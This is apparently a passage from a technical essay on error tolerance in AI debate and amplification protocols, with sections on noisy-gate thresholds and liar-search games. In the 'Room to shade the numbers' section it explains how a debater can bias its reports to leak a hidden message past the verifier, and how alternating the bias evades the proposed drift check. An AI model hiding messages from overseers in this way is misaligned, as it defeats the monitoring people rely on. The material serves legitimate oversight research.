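Checking all 1,000 steps by majority vote took 64 answers per step at p = 0.2, or 64,000 in total. With the paper's constants and K = 1, the debate uses fewer answers than such a vote only when the argument has more than about 200,000 steps. For the 1,000-step argument with 65 answers to each question, K is about 7 and a single dispute would take nearly a billion samples. This number is so large mostly because of how the theorem uses K. The proof needs the Lipschitz condition only for oracles within 1/d of the real judge, where this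 argument is much more stable than K = 7 implies. A value of d = 21 would be enough, which reduces the number of samples to about 390,000, or to about 65,000 with Hoeffding's bound. Even then, the debate would use about as many answers as asking every question 65 times, so it would have no advantage for an argument of this length.

These figures are for one debate, in which the honest side may have only a 60% chance of winning. In a discussion of the Lean version, Irving explained that this number only needs to be above one half, because repeating the debate can then raise the chance of a correct verdict. By Hoeffding's bound, taking the majority result of 231 debates is enough to bring the chance of a wrong verdict below 1%. Each debate needs the judge only if B aborts.

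In the proposed use, all of these questions are asked during training, when the two models learn by playing the game against each other and human raters settle the disputes. Once the models are in use, they still debate, but no human answers questions. The user trusts A's output unless B objects, so catching A's errors depends on whether training has taught B to object when it should.

### Measuring the judge without correcting it

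Suppose the judge approves a certain false step 60% of the time. An honest A reports 0.6. If B aborts, the verifier takes millions of samples and finds an approval rate very close to 0.6, so A wins the dispute. If the debate continues, the coin lands on approval of the false step in 60% of runs.

This counts as success under the theorem, because "honest" there means faithful to the judge's answers, whether or not they are correct. More samples let the verifier measure the judge's tendency to err more precisely, but they don't show which answer the judge should favor.

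In the two-draw picture of judgement, suppose 60% of people persistently hold the same false belief. If the verifier picks a new person at random each time, the answers are still independent draws with p = 0.6, as the theorem requires. If the verifier instead relies on a single reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings, the answers may not even be independent.

The theorem does offer some protection when the judge's error rate is low on every question. Suppose M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle that always answers correctly, and M decides correctly with that oracle. If the real judge errs with probability at most η on every question, those errors change M's chance of accepting by less than Kη. Adding Kη to the sum in the soundness proof gives at most 2/5 + Kη, so the honest side keeps a better-than-even chance as long as η is at most 1/(10K). This allows an error rate of 10% on each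 question for a machine with K = 1, and 0.01% for the argument that needs 1,000 yes answers and asks each question once. Longer or more fragile arguments need repetition inside M to compensate for the lower tolerance.

The bound depends on the largest error at any single question. If the judge is always wrong on one question, the largest error is 1 and the bound becomes K, which is no restriction when K is 1 or more. The Lipschitz condition gives this bound even if M never asks that question or depends little on the answer.

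Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Theorem 6.2 only partially addresses human fallibility, because it requires a computation that still reaches the right answer with a constant advantage over guessing. This limit leads to their closing question, about a judge who is wrong on some subset of questions. They also suggest that a better model might separate randomness in the answers from the verifier's lack of knowledge about the truth. A stochastic oracle doesn't make this distinction, because it represents both an evenly split public and an unanswerable question as p = 0.5.

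They also ask whether the provers, which the model assumes can predict human judgement very accurately, could work with only an approximate copy of the oracle. With K = 1, an honest A whose forecast is off by one percentage point, six times the tolerance, will almost certainly lose a dispute. Another question they leave open is how to handle arguments too long to write out in full, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) took up with a different protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

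### Room to shade the numbers

The tolerance exists because neither B nor the verifier can measure a noisy judge exactly, but a dishonest A can use it too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that wants both to win and to reveal something outside the debate's topic. In the paper's example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. A can prove that it is, but can choose evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame.

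In their formal version, A has a hidden message Q, either +1 or −1. A estimates each probability honestly and then adds ΔQ, so all its reports are slightly too high if Q is +1 and slightly too low if Q is −1. Holland and colleagues prove that a bias Δ below 1/(16d) barely affects the result. If M accepts with probability 0.7, a biased A still wins against an honest B with probability between 0.688 and 0.713. The information the transcript reveals about Q grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it has removed a constant share of the uncertainty about Q.

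With K = 1, the permitted bias is 1/2,400. Suppose the judge is evenly split at every step, and a reader who knows this tries to guess Q by counting the 1s in the transcript. The guess is right about 51% of the time after 1,000 rounds, about 80% after a million, and more than 99% after ten million. The transcript therefore leaks Q slowly, and the leak matters mainly for the very long computations that doubly-efficient debate was meant to handle.

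Holland and colleagues assume that the verifier sees every bit of the transcript. The 2023 protocol doesn't require this, and a verifier that reads only the disputed step and the final bit gets much less of the message. Their result applies more naturally to people who keep whole transcripts for audits or later reuse, a case they also raise. They show that an abort can reveal Q at once because it exposes A's exact figure. This depends on A reporting its sample average to full precision before adding the bias, so that the last digits reveal Q. They mention coarser reporting as a possible remedy but do not analyse it.

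Their own remedy lets B object not only to a single figure but also to a run of them, by claiming that A's figures have been biased in one direction over the last W rounds. The verifier then samples the judge at each of those rounds and adds up the signed differences between A's figures and its own. Errors from honest sampling partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √W, while the sum of a steady bias grows in proportion to W. A loses if the sum reaches √W/(4d) in either direction.

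With this check, an honest A still wins true claims with probability at least 3/5, while an A with a steady bias of 1/(d√W) or more wins with probability at most 1/150. To catch the bias of 1/(16d) that escaped before, W must be at least 256. With K = 1 and the constants that Holland and colleagues use, a drift challenge over 256 rounds takes about 11 billion samples. For a fixed W, the number of samples doesn't depend on T. But a bias just below the new limit still escapes, and in a long enough debate it will also reveal Q, so W must grow with T to keep the leak small.

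The check also detects only a bias that keeps the same direction. If A adds ΔQ in odd rounds and subtracts it in even rounds, the differences cancel within the window, so B finds no drift to report. A reader who knows the pattern can flip every second bit before counting and learn exactly as much about Q as from a steady bias. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check protects against the steady strategy.

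## How accurate each step of a recursive protocol must be

Doubly-efficient debate treats an argument as one long computation and has B look for a false step in it. A recursive protocol instead splits a question into sub-questions, and splits those again, until each piece is small enough for someone to judge directly. The claim that a drug is safe for children might depend on five sub-questions about dosage, side effects and so on, each of which depends on five more. A mistake at the bottom can affect every level above it, so the accuracy required of each judgement depends on how many judgements can affect the result.

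### Trees and paths

With five branches and eight rounds of splitting, the lowest level has 5⁸ = 390,625 questions, and the whole tree has

1 + 5 + 25 + … + 390,625 = 488,281

nodes. Each node takes one judgement. At the bottom this means answering a small question, and higher up it means combining five sub-answers into one answer.

Suppose each judgement is wrong with probability p, and each of the b sub-answers it relies on is wrong with probability q. By the union bound, the resulting answer is wrong with probability at most p + bq. With b = 5 and p = 0.1%, the bound is 0.1% at the bottom level, then 0.6%, 3.1%, 15.6% and 78.1% at successive levels up. At the next level it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. After eight splits, the bound is 488,281 × p, so keeping it at 1% for the final answer means each judgement can be wrong only about 2 times in 100 million.

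The bound assumes that any wrong sub-answer makes the answer above it wrong. Some ways of combining answers can tolerate some wrong sub-answers, but even the simplest chain eventually loses its information. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) considers a memory cell that copies one bit from each cycle to the next and flips it with probability p. After s cycles the bit is right with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2p)^s / 2. At p = 1% this is 57% after 100 cycles and about 50% after 1,000. Von Neumann called such an output "irrelevant" because it no longer depends on the input.

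In a debate, the judge checks only one path through the tree. Debater A answers the top question and the five questions below it. The judge checks that the top answer follows from those five, and debater B chooses one of them to dispute. A then answers the five questions below the disputed one, and the process repeats. After eight choices, a single bottom question remains, which the judge answers directly. The judge therefore makes nine judgements. To keep the total chance of failure at 1%, each judgement can have an error rate of about 1 in 900, which is about 54,000 times the rate the full tree allows.

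If errors are fresh, repeated questions reach either level of accuracy without much trouble. At p = 0.2, the fixed majority vote needs 99 answers per node for the tree and 38 for the path. The large difference is in the number of nodes: 48 million answers in total for the tree, and 342 for the path. (The figure for the path assumes that B can't steer the debate toward questions that the judge reliably gets wrong.)

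Along the path, an honest A must be more accurate than the judge. A has to state 41 answers, the top one and five more at each of eight levels, and B can win by choosing any one that the judge would reject. To keep the chance of giving any such answer to 1%, A can err only about once in 4,100 answers.

### Reliability amplification

Some plans for building AI systems have no opponent to choose a path, so errors anywhere in the tree matter. In one that Paul Christiano developed, many copies of a weak agent work together as a slower but stronger agent, a step he calls capability amplification. A new, fast agent then learns to imitate the group, and the process repeats with copies of the new agent. Each round adds a level to the tree. One call to the newest agent replaces running everything beneath it, but the errors still accumulate. If ten agents each fail 1% of the time and any failure ruins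 the joint result, the group fails nearly 10% of the time. After several rounds, the failure rate can approach 1 even if it started out tiny.

In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification to bring the failure rate back down between rounds. The goal is to combine copies of an agent that usually works into an agent of similar ability that fails much less often. He models the unreliable agent as a random draw that is aligned (it tries to do what its users want) with probability 1 − p and an adversary with probability p.

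This correction matters most when each new agent learns by imitation, because an imitator copies the group's failures too. An agent that learns by reinforcement responds to its average reward. If the overseer who assigns rewards between 0 and 1 fails at random 1% of the time, the average changes by at most 0.01, and the agent still has good reason to avoid actions that the overseer would score very low. Training must still be precise enough to remove rare bad decisions, or later rounds will multiply them.

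Christiano's scheme for a single decision uses three agents drawn separately. They talk, and each proposes an action. Each then approves any number of the three proposals, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most approvals.

If p = 1%, all three agents are aligned 97.03% of the time, and the choice is then a good one. At least two are adversaries 0.03% of the time, and we can count these cases as failures. In the remaining 2.94% of cases, two aligned agents face one adversary. If the aligned agents recognise each other's proposals as good and reject the third, each good proposal gets at least two approvals and the bad one gets only one, so the overall failure rate falls to 0.03%. But if the aligned agents can't tell good proposals from bad and approve only their own, the bad proposal is chosen in one draw out of three, and the failure rate is again about 1%, no better than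 one agent acting alone. If the bad proposal is chosen one time in ten, the failure rate is about 0.32%.

This makes the scheme weaker than the standard engineering remedy, which is to compute a result three times and take the majority. This turns an error rate p into 3p² − 2p³, which is of order p². Christiano expects his scheme to reach order p² only if two aligned agents can always find a correct consensus. He thinks it will more plausibly divide p by a constant, as in the example where 1% becomes 0.32%.

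Majority voting works less well for practical decisions than for calculations, partly because a decision may have many good answers. A calculation has only one right answer, so any two correct runs agree. Christiano imagines a decision with 99 good answers and one bad one, where the agent chooses among the hundred at random. In three draws, two answers match only about 3% of the time, so there is seldom a majority. If the agents can't discuss which answers are good, no procedure can bring the error below 1%.

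Long projects make this harder. Suppose three agents each propose the first move of their own plan. Adopting one move commits the group to that agent's plan, and if that agent fails later, the others may not understand the plan well enough to finish it. The agents therefore have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue, or at least one that two of them could continue, with the third able to settle a later dispute.

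The scheme also needs agents of similar ability. If the rare adversary is far more intelligent than the two aligned agents, it may persuade them in discussion. Even if it can't get its own proposal adopted, it can approve whichever of their proposals contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice. At p = 1%, about 3% of groups contain at least one adversary, so a clever adversary could make failures more frequent than with a single agent.

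Finally, agents who spend their time criticising proposals have less of it for the problem itself, so each round of reliability amplification makes the system somewhat less capable. Christiano states what the combined procedure must achieve as an inequality. Let capability amplification add Δ′ to ability and multiply the failure rate by R′, and let reliability amplification subtract Δ from ability and divide the failure rate by R. Undoing one round of error growth takes log R′ / log R rounds of correction, each at a cost of Δ, so the system gains on balance when

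Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

If combining agents multiplies errors by 5 and a vote divides them by 3, one step up in capability has to be worth about 1.5 steps of correction, or about four steps if the vote divides errors by only 1.5. Christiano called this condition quite plausible, though far from certain.

### A threshold for repeated voting

A judge who answers only yes or no avoids the problem of consensus, because any two correct answers to the same question match. We can then calculate how much error a recursive protocol can tolerate if it takes a vote at every node.

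Let each step use b sub-answers, each wrong with probability at most q, and let the step itself introduce a fresh error with probability p. A single run of the step is wrong with probability at most p + bq. Now run the step three times, each time with separately obtained sub-answers, and take the majority of the three results without error. The majority is wrong only if at least two runs are. There are three pairs of runs, so the new error rate satisfies

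q′ ≤ 3(p + bq)².

The error stays bounded however deep the tree is if some value of q reproduces itself, that is, if q = 3(p + bq)². Writing x for p + bq turns this into 3bx² − x + p = 0, which has a real solution only when

p ≤ 1/(12b).

With five branches (b = 5), the limit is 1/60, or about 1.7%. Without voting, a five-branch tree with eight splits tolerated 2 errors in 100 million. The table gives the bound on the chance of a wrong answer at the top for b = 5.

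| Rounds of splitting | No vote, p = 1% | Vote of three, p = 1% | Vote of three, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.04% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.04% | 0.27% |
| 4 | above 100% | 0.045% | 0.41% |
| 8 | above 100% | 0.045% | 0.98% |
| 12 | above 100% | 0.045% | 35% |

At p = 1%, the error levels off at 0.045% as the tree gets deeper. At p = 2%, just over the limit, the bound rises slowly with depth at first and then rapidly. It is still under 1% for a tree with eight splits, so staying below the limit is necessary for trees of arbitrary depth but not for shallow ones.

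The quadratic has a second solution, and if the error rate starts above it, the bound on the error grows at each level even when p is within the limit. For p = 1%, this solution is 0.89%. Voting therefore has to begin at the lowest level, because answers passed up from there without a vote have an error rate of 1%, which is already too high. A vote among five runs tolerates more error than a vote among three, because it replaces 3(p + bq)² with 10(p + bq)³. For b = 5, this raises the limit on p from 1.7% to 5.4%.

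The three runs need separate sub-answers because runs that share a wrong sub-answer go wrong together. Each answer then takes three runs, and each run needs five answers from the level below, so the work grows by a factor of 15 per level. Eight splits take about 8.2 billion runs. This is far more work than necessary if the judge's errors are independent each time it is asked. In that case, asking eleven times at each of the 488,281 nodes and passing only the majority answer up takes 5.4 million answers, and at p = 1% it fails about 0.02% of the time.

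The threshold is more useful in a training scheme like Christiano's, where one quick call to a trained agent replaces a whole subtree. Each new level takes only 15 calls per answer, however many levels are below it, and the number of votes doesn't have to grow with depth. The calls must still fail independently.

### When the vote itself can fail

Those figures assume that someone counts the votes correctly. Let the vote give the wrong result with probability v even when the majority of runs is right. The recursion becomes

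q′ ≤ v + 3(p + bq)²,

and the condition for a stable error rate becomes p + bv ≤ 1/(12b). Errors in voting count b times, because the results of b votes feed every step. If voting and reasoning are equally unreliable, each may fail with probability at most 1/(12b(b + 1)). For b = 5 this is 1/360, or 0.28%, a sixth of what an error-free vote would allow.

Von Neumann introduced this kind of calculation in lectures published in 1956. He wanted to know how a machine or a brain could work reliably when its parts do not. His basic part was a majority gate, which has three inputs and outputs whichever value, 0 or 1, at least two of them carry. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability v, independently of everything else. Fixing one input at 0 makes the gate compute "and", and fixing it at 1 makes it compute "or", so majority gates and negation together can carry out any logical calculation.

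Von Neumann protects a network one level at a time. He makes three copies of the already protected version of everything before the last gate. Each input to the last gate now has three versions, and an extra majority gate reduces them to one. The last gate then performs its original operation on the corrected inputs. Levels of gates that compute therefore alternate with levels of gates that correct errors.

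The correcting gates are in the most favourable position, because their three inputs ought to be identical. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently, the output is wrong with probability

v + (1 − 2v)(3η² − 2η³).

Repeated correction can keep the error down only if this is sometimes smaller than η. Suppose the inputs are only slightly better than a coin flip, with η = 1/2 − t for a small t. A perfect majority of three multiplies the advantage t by almost 1.5, and the gate's own noise multiplies the result by 1 − 2v. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2v) > 1, which requires v < 1/6. Larger advantages grow by a smaller factor, so at v = 1/6 or above, correction fails from any starting point, and the output of a long calculation becomes no better than a coin flip. Below 1/6, repeated correction holds the error at about v + 3v², which is roughly 10% for gates that fail 8%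 of the time.

The calculating gates tolerate less error. Their inputs carry different messages, so an error on any one of them may matter, and the errors add instead of cancelling. This lowers the tolerable failure rate for von Neumann's complete construction to 0.73%. The rough condition above gives nearly the same limit for b = 3, 1/144 or 0.69%. When each gate fails 0.41% of the time, the outputs of the whole network are wrong 2% of the time. Von Neumann noted that repeating the triplication at each step could raise the 0.73% limit, but that the 1/6 limit was essential to the method. He also called the construction impractical, because each added level triples the number of gates. Protecting a chain of twenty gates would take about 3.5 billion gates.

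It took until 1991 to prove that 1/6 is a real limit for such gates and not just a weakness of the method. Hajek and Weller showed that a formula made of three-input gates can compute reliably below that error rate and can't at or above it, whatever the gates do. A formula is a network in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate, like a recursion that uses every sub-answer once. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number k of inputs. Reliable computation by formulas is possible if and only if

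v < 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. For k = 3, C(2, 1) is 2, and the limit is 1/2 − 2/6 = 1/6. For k = 5, C(4, 2) is 6, and the limit is 1/2 − 8/30 = 7/30, or about 23%. With 101 inputs it is about 44%, and it approaches one half as k grows.

In this theorem, "reliable" means only that one fixed error rate below one half is achievable for every function, so an output that is right 55% of the time on every input would count. Because this requirement is so weak, the negative half of the theorem is strong. Whatever the formula computes, some input bits have to pass through many gates, and above the limit each gate adds more noise than it can remove. The exact limit isn't known for networks that may reuse results. An earlier bound by Evans and Schulman rules out reliable computation with three-input gates that fail more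 than about 21% of the time. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) leaves open whether that bound is the best possible.

These limits do not contradict the earlier results on noisy judges, where an ordinary program tallies the judge's answers without making mistakes. With such a program, any error rate below one half is tolerable if the errors are independent. In von Neumann's model, the component that takes the vote is as unreliable as the rest. At an error rate of 20%, the theorem implies that a formula of three-input gates that checks whether 1,000 steps all hold must be wrong at least 38% of the time on some input. A verifier using a judge who errs 20% of the time can do the same check and fail only 1% of the time by asking about 6,700 questions.

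A protocol designer should therefore have a program count the answers wherever they are simple enough to count. This isn't always possible. In Christiano's scheme, the agents must judge which proposals deserve approval, and a judge who reads five long reports and states what most of them conclude acts as a noisy five-input gate.

Adding voters helps only up to a point in such cases, because the output can't be more reliable than the last component that handles it. Sun gives a formula for how many inputs are enough to reach a target error rate above that component's own. If the inputs are wrong 20% of the time and the gate fails 1% of the time, the formula gives 23 inputs for an overall error of 2%, though an exact calculation shows that 13 are enough. No number of inputs brings the error below 1%. Von Neumann avoided this limit with a method he called multiplexing, in which each message travels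 on a bundle of N lines and is never reduced to a single line. The bundle counts as "yes" when nearly all of its lines are on and as "no" when nearly all are off. With large enough bundles, the chance of misreading one can be as small as desired, although each gate remains as noisy as before.

### Questions the agent usually gets wrong

Every threshold so far assumes that errors are independent and that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Von Neumann chose independence because it was simpler, but he admitted that it would be much more realistic to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network. If three inputs can fail together, the bound of order η² no longer holds, and only the general bound remains, in which the errors add.

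A reader of Christiano's proposal objected to the second assumption because voting increases the error rate on questions that an agent usually gets wrong, even if it improves the agent on most others. In a recursion, this error rate grows with each level. If an agent errs 60% of the time on a question, taking the majority of three answers at each of three successive levels raises the rate to 65%, 72% and then 80%.

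Christiano replies that reliability amplification was not meant for this case. In his model, an aligned agent behaves acceptably on all inputs, and the probability p is over which agent is drawn. Suppose 1% of agents fail on everything and the rest never fail. Three independently drawn agents then include two or more bad ones 0.03% of the time. If instead every agent fails on the same 1% of questions, the errors are persistent and a majority vote does not correct them. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, security amplification, which aims to make the bad questions harder to find.

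He measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input, not by the share of inputs that are bad. A question that takes an astronomically long search to find will hardly ever come up, but a single well-known trick question may come up all the time if someone benefits from asking it. This measure suits debate because B is rewarded for finding the questions that the judge gets wrong.

Christiano suggested meta-execution, in which many agents process an input together and none of them sees the whole of it. Suppose an agent misbehaves whenever it reads a certain phrase. If one agent handles the structure of the sentence and others each handle a word, no agent has to read the whole phrase. The agents can also vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't rely on a particular phrase appearing in their internal messages. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own,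 though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

The two kinds of amplification would work in sequence. If security amplification succeeded, an input that had made the agent fail every time would make it fail only occasionally and at random, and voting could then reduce those failures. Unless security amplification comes first, the recursion passes a persistent error up to higher levels without reducing it.

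The same reader asked where a failure that doesn't depend on the input would come from, since it is hard to see why an agent that is safe on every question would ever fail. One possible source is training, because separate runs can turn out differently by chance and a small share might go badly. In that case, drawing three agents means training three. Three copies of one trained model would all be sound or all be faulty, so a vote among them would not change p.

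## Searching when a limited number of answers are lies

The second view of judge error assumes that at most e answers are wrong, but these may be whichever answers do the most harm. This fixed limit lets the verifier reach certainty instead of a high probability. If debater B has already pointed to a step, the verifier can repeat the question until one answer has come up e + 1 times, which takes at most 2e + 1 answers. That answer must be correct, because at most e answers are wrong. Finding the faulty step without B's help is harder, and mathematicians have studied that problem since the 1960s as a parlour game.

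### Twenty questions with a liar

In a Rényi–Ulam game, a responder thinks of an object and a questioner has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions, some of which the responder answers falsely. Alfréd Rényi described the game in 1961, with a given percentage of answers wrong because the responder "misunderstands the question or does not know certain facts". Stanisław Ulam, apparently unaware of Rényi's paper, asked in his 1976 autobiography how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the responder may lie once or twice. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys the many variants and, as is usual in this field, uses "lie" for honest mistakes too.

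With no lies, 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one item among a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A simple way to protect against one lie is to number the items and ask for each of the 20 binary digits of the item's number twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree. They can disagree for only one digit, so the total is at most 41 questions. A better method needs far fewer, and a counting argument gives a lower bound on the number needed.

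Suppose a strategy always finds the item within q questions despite up to e lies. The item and the positions of the lies together determine every answer, so each combination produces one string of q yeses and noes. Two combinations with different items cannot produce the same string, or the questioner could not tell the items apart. Two combinations with the same item but different lies give strings that differ at the first place where only one of them has a lie. All the strings are therefore different, and only 2^q strings exist. Writing C(q, i) for the number of ways to choose i answers out of q, we get

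n × (C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, e)) ≤ 2^q.

For a million items and one lie, the bracket is q + 1. With 24 questions, the left side is 25 million, which exceeds the right side's 16.8 million. With 25 questions, the left side is 26 million and the right side is 33.6 million, so at least 25 questions are necessary. For two lies, the left side is still larger at 28 questions (407 million against 268 million) but smaller at 29 (436 million against 537 million), so at least 29 are necessary.

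The inequality shows only that fewer questions can't work. Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough when there is one lie, and he and two colleagues later proved that 29 are enough for two. Others have since found the exact minimum for a million items and any number of lies. For e lies, it is 3e + 26 when e is at least nine.

| Lies allowed | Fewest questions for a million items | Asking for each digit separately |
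|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 41 |
| 2 | 29 | 62 |
| 3 | 33 | 83 |
| 4 | 36 | 104 |
| 9 | 53 | 209 |

For other numbers of items, the counting bound is exact or nearly exact when there are few lies. With one lie, a strategy attains the bound for every even number of items. With two lies, the minimum number of questions is at most one above the bound. For example, four items with two lies require eight questions, while the bound gives seven.

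### Weighing the candidates

Good strategies use a method that Elwyn Berlekamp developed in the 1960s, when he was studying how to send a message over a noisy line if the sender can see what arrives. A candidate remains possible as long as it contradicts at most e of the answers. If it contradicts i of them and k questions are left, its weight is the number of ways to place the remaining lies:

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, e − i).

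Candidates with fewer answers against them weigh more, because the responder could still lie more times if one of them were the right answer. With k questions left, dividing a candidate's weight by 2^k gives the chance that it would survive if the responder answered by flipping a coin. *LIAR!* (Spencer, 2003) uses this random play to prove the counting bound a second way. With 100 items, ten questions and one lie, the total weight is 100 × 11 = 1,100, so coin flips leave 1,100/1,024 candidates on average. Because this average is more than one, some sequence of answers leaves at least two candidates, so no strategy can guarantee finding the right item.

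Each question divides the total weight exactly between the two possible answers, so the questioner should split it as evenly as possible. Once the total exceeds 2^k, the questioner can no longer be sure of winning.

In a game with eight items and one lie, the counting bound requires at least six questions. In this example, the item to be found is number 5, and the responder lies in the first answer.

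| Question: is it among … | Answer | Contradict no answer | Contradict one answer | Weight | Limit 2^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1–8 | | 56 | 64 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | yes (a lie) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 28 | 32 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | yes | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 14 | 16 |
| 1, 3, 5 | yes | 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | no | | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | no | | 3, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | no | | 5 | 1 | 1 |

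After the fourth answer, every remaining candidate contradicts exactly one answer. The questioner therefore knows that the responder has used its one lie, though not which answer it was. The last two answers must be true, so each of the last two questions can halve the remaining candidates. At the end, the questioner knows both the item and which answer was the lie.

The same method works for Ulam's million. Twenty halving questions leave one candidate that fits every answer and up to 20 that contradict exactly one, one for each answer that might have been the lie. With five questions left, the total weight is at most 6 + 20 = 26, below the limit of 32. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) shows how to finish from there. The next question asks whether the number is either the candidate that fits every answer or one of 11 of the others, which leaves a weight of 16 after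 a yes and 10 after a no.

A human judge may prefer to answer many questions in one sitting. The questioner can ask all 20 halving questions at once, because each is about one binary digit. Pelc reports that for any fixed number of lies, if n is a large enough power of two, the questioner can ask all the remaining questions in a second batch and still need no more questions than in a fully adaptive game.

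### The first wrong line

The questions in the small game would be hard for a real judge to answer. In the earlier calculation, which has 1,000 running totals, every total from the first mistake on is wrong. Few people could say directly whether the first mistake is in line 1, 2, 5 or 6, but they can say whether the total at line 500 is right. This is a comparison question, because it amounts to asking whether the first mistake comes after line 500.

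Rivest and colleagues showed in 1980 that comparison questions are almost as good as arbitrary ones. The minimum number for n items and e lies is

log₂ n + e log₂ log₂ n + a term of order e log e.

For 1,000 lines, the first term is about 10 and the second adds about 3.3 for each lie. Little is lost because moving the dividing line down by one moves only one candidate across it, so some position splits the weight almost evenly.

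For 1,000 lines and one lie, the counting bound requires at least 14 questions, and Spencer's 1984 strategy always succeeds with 15. For two lies, the bound is 18, and a later method needs at most 20. Plain halving, in which the verifier repeats each question until one answer has appeared more times than the number of lies allowed, could need 21 questions for one lie and 32 for two.

The verifier can save more questions if mistakes are more likely in some lines than in others. *The Entropy of Lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) extends the 1980 result to this case. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the mistake is in one of 16 difficult lines and a 50% chance that it is in one of the other 984, with all lines in each group equally likely. The paper's formula gives an average of roughly 8 questions plus 2.9 for each lie.

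### When lies are a share of the answers

A judge who answers more questions will usually make more mistakes, so a fixed number of lies is a strange assumption for a long debate. The natural alternative is to let the responder lie in a fraction r of the answers. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) found that the questioner needs a number of questions proportional to log n if r is below a threshold, and that no number of questions is enough if r is above it.

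| Rule | Threshold for r |
|---|---|
| The responder sees all the questions before answering | 1/4 |
| Questions depend on earlier answers, and the limit applies to the whole game | 1/3 |
| Questions depend on earlier answers, and the limit holds at every moment | 1/2 |

*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 2004) gives results for the thresholds themselves. At exactly 1/4, the questioner can still win with a fixed set of questions, but the number of questions has to grow in proportion to n. Under the other two rules, the responder wins at exactly 1/3 with any list of at least five items, and at exactly 1/2 with any list of at least three.

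The figure of 1/4 comes from comparing pairs of items. If the questions are fixed in advance, each item has a fixed list of true answers. A responder can make two items indistinguishable by lying in half of the places where their lists differ, so that half of those answers fit one item and half fit the other. A question separates the most pairs, about half of them, when its true answer is yes for half of the items. Two lists therefore differ, on average, in at most about half of their places. At least one pair differs in no more places than the average, so lies in a quarter of the answers are enough to make that pair indistinguishable. If the responder lies in less than a quarter of the answers, the questioner can identify the item by asking enough random questions, because every pair of lists will then differ in nearly half of its places.

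If the questioner can react to the answers, only the candidates still in play need separating, and the obstacle is a group of three. Whatever the question, at least two of the three are on the same side, so the responder can always give an answer that contradicts at most one of them. Once one candidate is out, the responder turns each answer against whichever of the remaining two has fewer against it. To eliminate two candidates the questioner then needs e + 1 answers against each of them, and by that time there are e against the survivor as well. The total is 3e + 2, which is more than q if e is at least a third of q. (This also explains why four items with two lies take eight questions and not seven.)

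Spencer and Winkler's strategy comes arbitrarily close to this limit. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang, 2022) describes how it works. The questioner ranks the candidates by how many answers contradict each, then asks whether the item has an odd position in the ranking. Either answer adds about one to the total number of contradictions for the top three candidates. After q questions that total is about q, but three survivors could have at most 3rq between them, which is less than q when r is below 1/3. So at most two candidates remain, and a similar count rules out one of them. The paper also shows that the questioner can get arbitrarily close to 1/3 with a constant number of batches of questions, though that number has to grow as the gap to 1/3 shrinks.

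Dhagat and colleagues give a strategy that is easier to picture. The questioner repeatedly halves the range and trusts each answer until a contradiction appears. If one answer places the item in a range, a second denies that it is in the left half, and a third denies that it is in the right half, at least one of the three is a lie. The questioner discards all three and returns to the previous range. Discarding a lie therefore removes at most two true answers, so if less than a third of all answers are lies, enough true answers remain to finish. For 1,000 lines this takes about 50 questions at r = 0.2 and about 200 at r = 0.3. These figures assume the judge can say whether the mistake is in a given block of lines. If the judge can only make comparisons, their upper bound rises to about 500 and 8,000 questions, although later work has improved it.

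The threshold rises to 1/2 when the limit must hold after every answer, because the responder can no longer lie often at the start and make up for it with true answers later. After i questions, the questioner can drop any candidate with more than ri answers against it, without knowing how long the game will last. With three candidates, one may be eliminated after a few questions. The other two can't both survive a long run of questions that separate them, because one of them will have close to half of all the answers against it, or more. But this limit is hard for a judge to meet. At r = 0.2, the first four answers must all be right, since one wrong answer in four is already 25%.

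When the fraction of lies allowed over the whole game is between 1/3 and 1/2, the questioner can still narrow down the candidates. Pelc cites Borgstrom and Kosaraju's result that a number of comparison questions proportional to log n is enough to reduce them to a list whose length doesn't depend on n. Someone could then examine that short list by other means.

A questioner can overcome independent random errors at any rate below 1/2, as in the noisy searches discussed earlier. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.4, the share of wrong answers settles near 40% and, after an initial stretch, stays below, say, 45%. Random errors therefore behave almost like lies that obey a limit at every moment, and Pelc uses this to derive the result for random errors from the result for such lies. But if an adversary chooses which 40% of the answers are wrong, the questioner can't reliably find one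 item among five.

### Why separate votes on every step fail

These thresholds assume that the questioner may ask about any set of items. Dhagat and colleagues also show that if the questioner can ask only for one binary digit of the item's number at a time, any positive fraction of lies defeats the search when the list is long enough.

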